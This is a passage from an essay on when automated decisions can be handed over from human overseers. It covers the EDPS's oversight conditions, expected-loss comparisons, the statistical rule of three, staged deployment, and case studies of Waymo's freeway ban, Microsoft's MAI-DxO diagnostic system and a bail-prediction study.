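Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. OQ wanted to know why she had a low score and to correct the data behind it. A named official can hear such a complaint, explain the decision and change it, and a court can ask that official to account for it. These benefits remain even if the official's routine checks don't make decisions more accurate. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for concentrating on reducing risk and neglecting roles like these.

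This is a strong reason to keep a person available, but it doesn't justify having one approve every decision. An appeals officer who handles 50 disputes a month can give each claimant a proper hearing, which is impossible for one who signs 400 files a day. The appeals officer also needs the power to change the result. Otherwise the role becomes a moral crumple zone, in which someone with little control takes the blame. Someone must also act on the pattern of complaints. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunals cancelled individual bills for years while the government kept sending out new ones.

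### The data protection supervisor's conditions

The EDPS, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS presents these as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

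To be free to override an automated decision, an overseer needs the authority to change it as well as the technical means. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised Ofqual but had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The condition about intentions is the least familiar of the four. An overseer may be able to stop an unfair decision but see no reason to. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with advice from either an ordinary AI or one designed to be fair. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Training them to understand the software would not have solved this,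 because they were doing what they thought their employer wanted.

The EDPS therefore gives much of the responsibility to employers. They should allow enough time for reviews, show staff examples of the system failing, and make sure nobody suffers for overriding it. For important decisions, two people can judge the same case independently, so that the second doesn't just follow the first. Outside auditors should examine how the overseers behave as well as how the software performs. One such audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. A rate that high is a reason to examine how the officers reached their decisions.

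Meeting all four conditions would not guarantee good oversight. The students in the 1999 flight simulation seem to have met them, yet they monitored worse with the computer's help than without it. The EDPS therefore calls for standard ways to measure whether overseers detect and correct errors. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or a limit on how often they may override correct decisions.

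## How can one tell that a decision is ready to be handed over?

European law sets no minimum accuracy for a machine or its overseer, so an institution that wants to hand over a decision has to set its own tests. It needs to know whether the machine alone would do less harm than the best arrangement that includes a person, how strong the evidence is, and whether people could notice and undo the machine's errors.

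### Comparing the losses

For each way of arranging the work, a department can estimate

*expected loss = (number of errors × harm per error), added up over every kind of error, + cost of review time.*

The review formula given earlier predicts how many errors an officer would leave uncorrected. The harm must include what claimants suffer as well as what the department pays, because counting only the department's costs can make a scheme like Robodebt look profitable.

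In the triage example, the department's machine gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong and officers have 50 hours for review. Suppose an officer's hour costs $40 and each error does $500 of harm.

| Arrangement | Errors left | Harm | Review time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 200 | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
| Officers check every claim briefly | 258 | $129,000 | $2,000 | $131,000 |
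| Officers check 1,000 selected claims carefully | 137 | $68,500 | $2,000 | $70,500 |

If the department now checks every claim, it would gain $31,000 by removing the officers, but almost twice as much by keeping them and changing which claims they read. The machine working alone should therefore be compared with the best arrangement anyone can find, which may not be the current one.

If the machine improves until it gets only 20 claims wrong, while the officers and the triage program stay as good as before, careful review of 1,000 claims would repair about seven errors and introduce about ten. The machine alone would then be about $3,300 cheaper. But suppose it also makes one disastrous error in every 10,000 claims, in which a family loses its home and the harm comes to $50,000. Review is then worth keeping if it would stop more than about 7% of those disasters. The decision therefore depends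 on what share of these errors review would catch. The department has probably never measured that share, and it may never have seen an error of this kind.

A department also has to repeat the comparison as its software improves, because the result goes out of date. In chess, human help lost its value within a few years. The department should also count the officers' loss of practice as a disadvantage of automation, although its effects appear later and are hard to measure.

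### How much evidence is enough?

A machine that makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 cases can easily get through a long test without making one. Statisticians judge such a clean record with a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* independent cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from the chance of a clean run. A machine that fails at a rate *p* gets through *n* cases without failing with probability

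*(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).*

If the failure rate were higher than about 3/*n*, a run of *n* decisions without a failure would be less than 5% likely.

To show that a machine fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 cases in all, and if they see two, about 63,000. They can't throw out the failure and start again with the same machine, because even a bad machine will produce a clean run if it gets enough attempts.

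The rule also assumes that checkers notice every failure. If they catch only 27% of errors, as players of the baggage-screening game did with the rarest items, they would need about 111,000 cases without a detected failure to reach the same conclusion.

The test cases have to resemble the ones the software will handle later. If a department tests its software on 30,000 claims from one spring, it learns mostly how the software performs on that spring's claims, and no formula shows how far the result still holds once benefits or types of fraud change.

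Strictly, the count of cases should start again with each new version of the software. Few institutions could collect 30,000 new cases after every update, and most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so the old results are still some evidence. But even an update meant to fix a fault needs its own evidence. US regulators are investigating whether a software update by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, failed to stop its cars from passing school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

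Well-known measures of AI ability often set a much lower standard than unattended work needs. The research group METR estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data in which this length falls to about a quarter at an 80% success rate. At that ratio, a system that completed half of all eight-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about two hours, and it would still fail one in five of those.

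### Errors that people can notice and undo

How much evidence a department needs in advance depends on how much damage the machine could do before someone stopped it. A rough measure is

*errors before anyone notices = cases per day × error rate × days until someone notices.*

Suppose software decides 2,000 claims a day and a fault makes 1% of the decisions wrong. A department that notices the fault after five working days has 100 errors to correct, but if it takes 500 working days to notice, roughly as long as Michigan ran its automatic fraud findings, it has 10,000.

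The evidence needed also depends on how easily the department can undo an error. The department could reasonably let the machine choose which forms to send claimants after a short trial, but it should demand far more evidence before letting the machine stop payments, even if the machine's error rate were the same in both jobs.

### Handing over in stages

No test can fully show how software will behave unattended, but a department can begin where the software's mistakes would do the least harm. It can first run the software silently, letting it decide every claim while nobody sees or acts on its decisions and the officers carry on as before. Afterwards, someone independent reviews the claims on which the officers and the software differed and works out which decision was right. That person also needs to check a sample of the claims on which they agreed, because both may have made the same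 mistake.

Silent running takes few resources and is nearly harmless, but it doesn't show how people will react to the system. Fraudsters don't adapt to a system that isn't in use, and claimants don't phone to complain about decisions they never received. The next stage is therefore limited use, perhaps in one office or only for decisions in the claimant's favour. The machine could start by releasing payments while officers decide every suspension.

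As the machine handles more of the work, officers can audit it by deciding a random sample of claims without seeing its answers. By the rule of three, 300 audits without an error would indicate, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. A sample of that size is enough to detect a general decline, but not to rule out rare disasters.

The department also needs a way to return decisions to its officers, and it should test this before it has to rely on it. If it already switches the machine off on some days to keep officers in practice, it can use those days to see how large a backlog builds up. It should decide before the trial starts how many wrong suspensions would end it, because managers who have already promised the savings will find reasons to continue.

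California requires stages like these for driverless cars. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles in each phase, which is a low bar. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that a car has fewer than about 60 such crashes per million miles, whereas human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four.

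Much therefore depends on California's other requirement, a "safety case" in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The rules also let the state restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, so it can withdraw part of a permission without revoking all of it.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

California took back part of Waymo's permission in November 2026, although the company's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers. By the end of June they had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for average drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes where average drivers would have had about 58.

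Waymo did these calculations itself, but the crash reports are public and required by federal rules, and the company's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. The human figure includes an allowance for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached the conclusion in the title of its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

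Average drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so they are not the best human alternative. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This is closer to the comparison needed for the expected-loss test. Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff in unusual situations, so they are not entirely on their own.

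All the crash rates on Waymo's page are for ordinary streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to Brian Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

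Waymo knew about this weakness. In June it had recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal reports that it did not yet have a remedy.

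Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closures and its cars hit nothing. A count of injuries would therefore have missed the problem, even though a car that drives among road workers could easily kill one. Waymo also accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Even zero deaths in 271 million miles would only show that the rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all US driving.

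The record justifies letting these cars carry passengers on streets like the ones they already use. If average drivers drove those miles instead, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles, so holding the cars back until the evidence was perfect would hurt people too. The record doesn't justify driving on freeways with roadworks, or in snow, which is rare in the cities Waymo measured. California's decision fits this evidence because it left the cars on city streets and barred them from freeways until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault. After two recalls for similar faults, the state would be right to ask for results from tests on closed lanes, not just a description of the new software.

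### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The evidence for Microsoft's MAI-DxO supports a much smaller step. In this system, several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of the system that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, compared with 47%.

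The 2025 test described earlier used the same 304 hard cases, but its doctors could not look anything up. The Korean reporter Park Jeong-min writes in *의사보다 낫네* (2026) that physicians without references scored 22% in the new study, so textbooks and internet searches seem to have helped but did not close most of the gap.

Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the margin of error on 83% of 304 cases is about four percentage points. The choice of physicians matters more, because they were generalists, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases like these, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The generalists also worked without the system, so the figures can't show whether it would do better alone than a specialist who uses it. In a rural clinic with no specialist, though, a generalist with a textbook may be the right comparison.

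The system was wrong on about 52 of the 304 hard cases, and its 83% score doesn't measure how much harm those errors would have done. Even if none of its answers had been dangerous, by the rule of three the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1%. All the cases were unusual enough for a leading journal to publish, so they can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether patients would fare better.

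A hospital might not learn of a wrong diagnosis for months, and some treatments can't be undone. It would also have to deal with new versions, because much of the improvement came from the underlying general-purpose AI models, which their makers keep replacing.

These results justify trying the system in hospitals and perhaps consulting it when a generalist is stuck, but not letting it diagnose patients unsupervised. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Silent running would suit a hospital well. Physicians could record their diagnosis before anyone saw the system's, and researchers could compare both with what the patient turned out to have.

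### Which decisions should stay with people?

Every test so far assumes that someone can say what counts as an error. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) doubts that this is possible for some decisions. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, he separates questions of fact from questions of judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and a patient should want whichever diagnostician is more accurate. How many immigrants a country should admit, or whether one person's music matters more than a neighbour's quiet, depends on what people value. Schneier expects machines to apply the rules once people have settled them, and to send hard cases back to people.

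The distinction is useful, but a single decision often involves both fact and judgement. How likely a scan is to show cancer is a question of fact, while how many healthy women a clinic should call back to find one more cancer is a question of judgement. The expected-loss formula also combines the two, because a department can measure how often each error happens, but someone has to decide that a stopped payment is four times as bad as a fraudulent one. Similarly, one reader commented under Schneier's essay that even with proof that driverless cars kill fewer people, a society might find the deaths they do cause less acceptable.

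In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw attention to a different distinction, between tasks with answers that people can verify and open-ended ones. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on the two. The two distinctions often coincide, since nobody can look up the right immigration policy. But the answers to some questions of fact are also very hard to verify. For example, an employer that rejects an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job.

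The distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks is more useful than Schneier's for deciding whether a machine is ready, because a department can't count errors, apply the rule of three or audit a sample unless it can find out afterwards which decisions were wrong. Schneier's distinction concerns who is entitled to decide, which would matter even if a machine's answers to open-ended questions were excellent.

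One objection to reserving judgement for people is that they are inconsistent and biased. Another of Schneier's readers remarked that their answers can depend on whether they have had lunch. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law told them to consider mainly whether the defendant would come back to court, which is a prediction, even though the decision looks like a judgement about a person.

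Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand cases, using the charges and the defendant's record and age, but not race. A defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so they could not check the model's predictions for jailed defendants directly. Instead, they used the fact that some judges released more people than others in similar cases. They started with the defendants that lenient judges had released and let the model choose which to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. Then they compared how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judges did.

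In a simulation for the whole city, the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more missed court dates. The researchers could get most of these gains while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model rated in the riskiest 1%. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also predicted better than they did, probably because it applied their usual reasoning without their day-to-day inconsistency.

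These results come from simulations in which the model decided no real cases. Judges may also have had good reasons for their decisions that the model did not include, such as a defendant caring for young children. The study is therefore stronger evidence that judges predict badly than that courts should replace them with the model. It would justify a staged trial in which judges see the model's prediction.

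It also weakens the argument for leaving a decision to people merely because it seems to require judgement. But the model's predictions could not determine whether to aim for 25% fewer missed court dates, 42% fewer people in jail, or something in between. That choice depends on how much a missed court date matters compared with weeks in jail for someone who has not been convicted. If people are inconsistent about such questions, lawmakers have a reason to answer them once, in public, instead of leaving them to each judge in every case.
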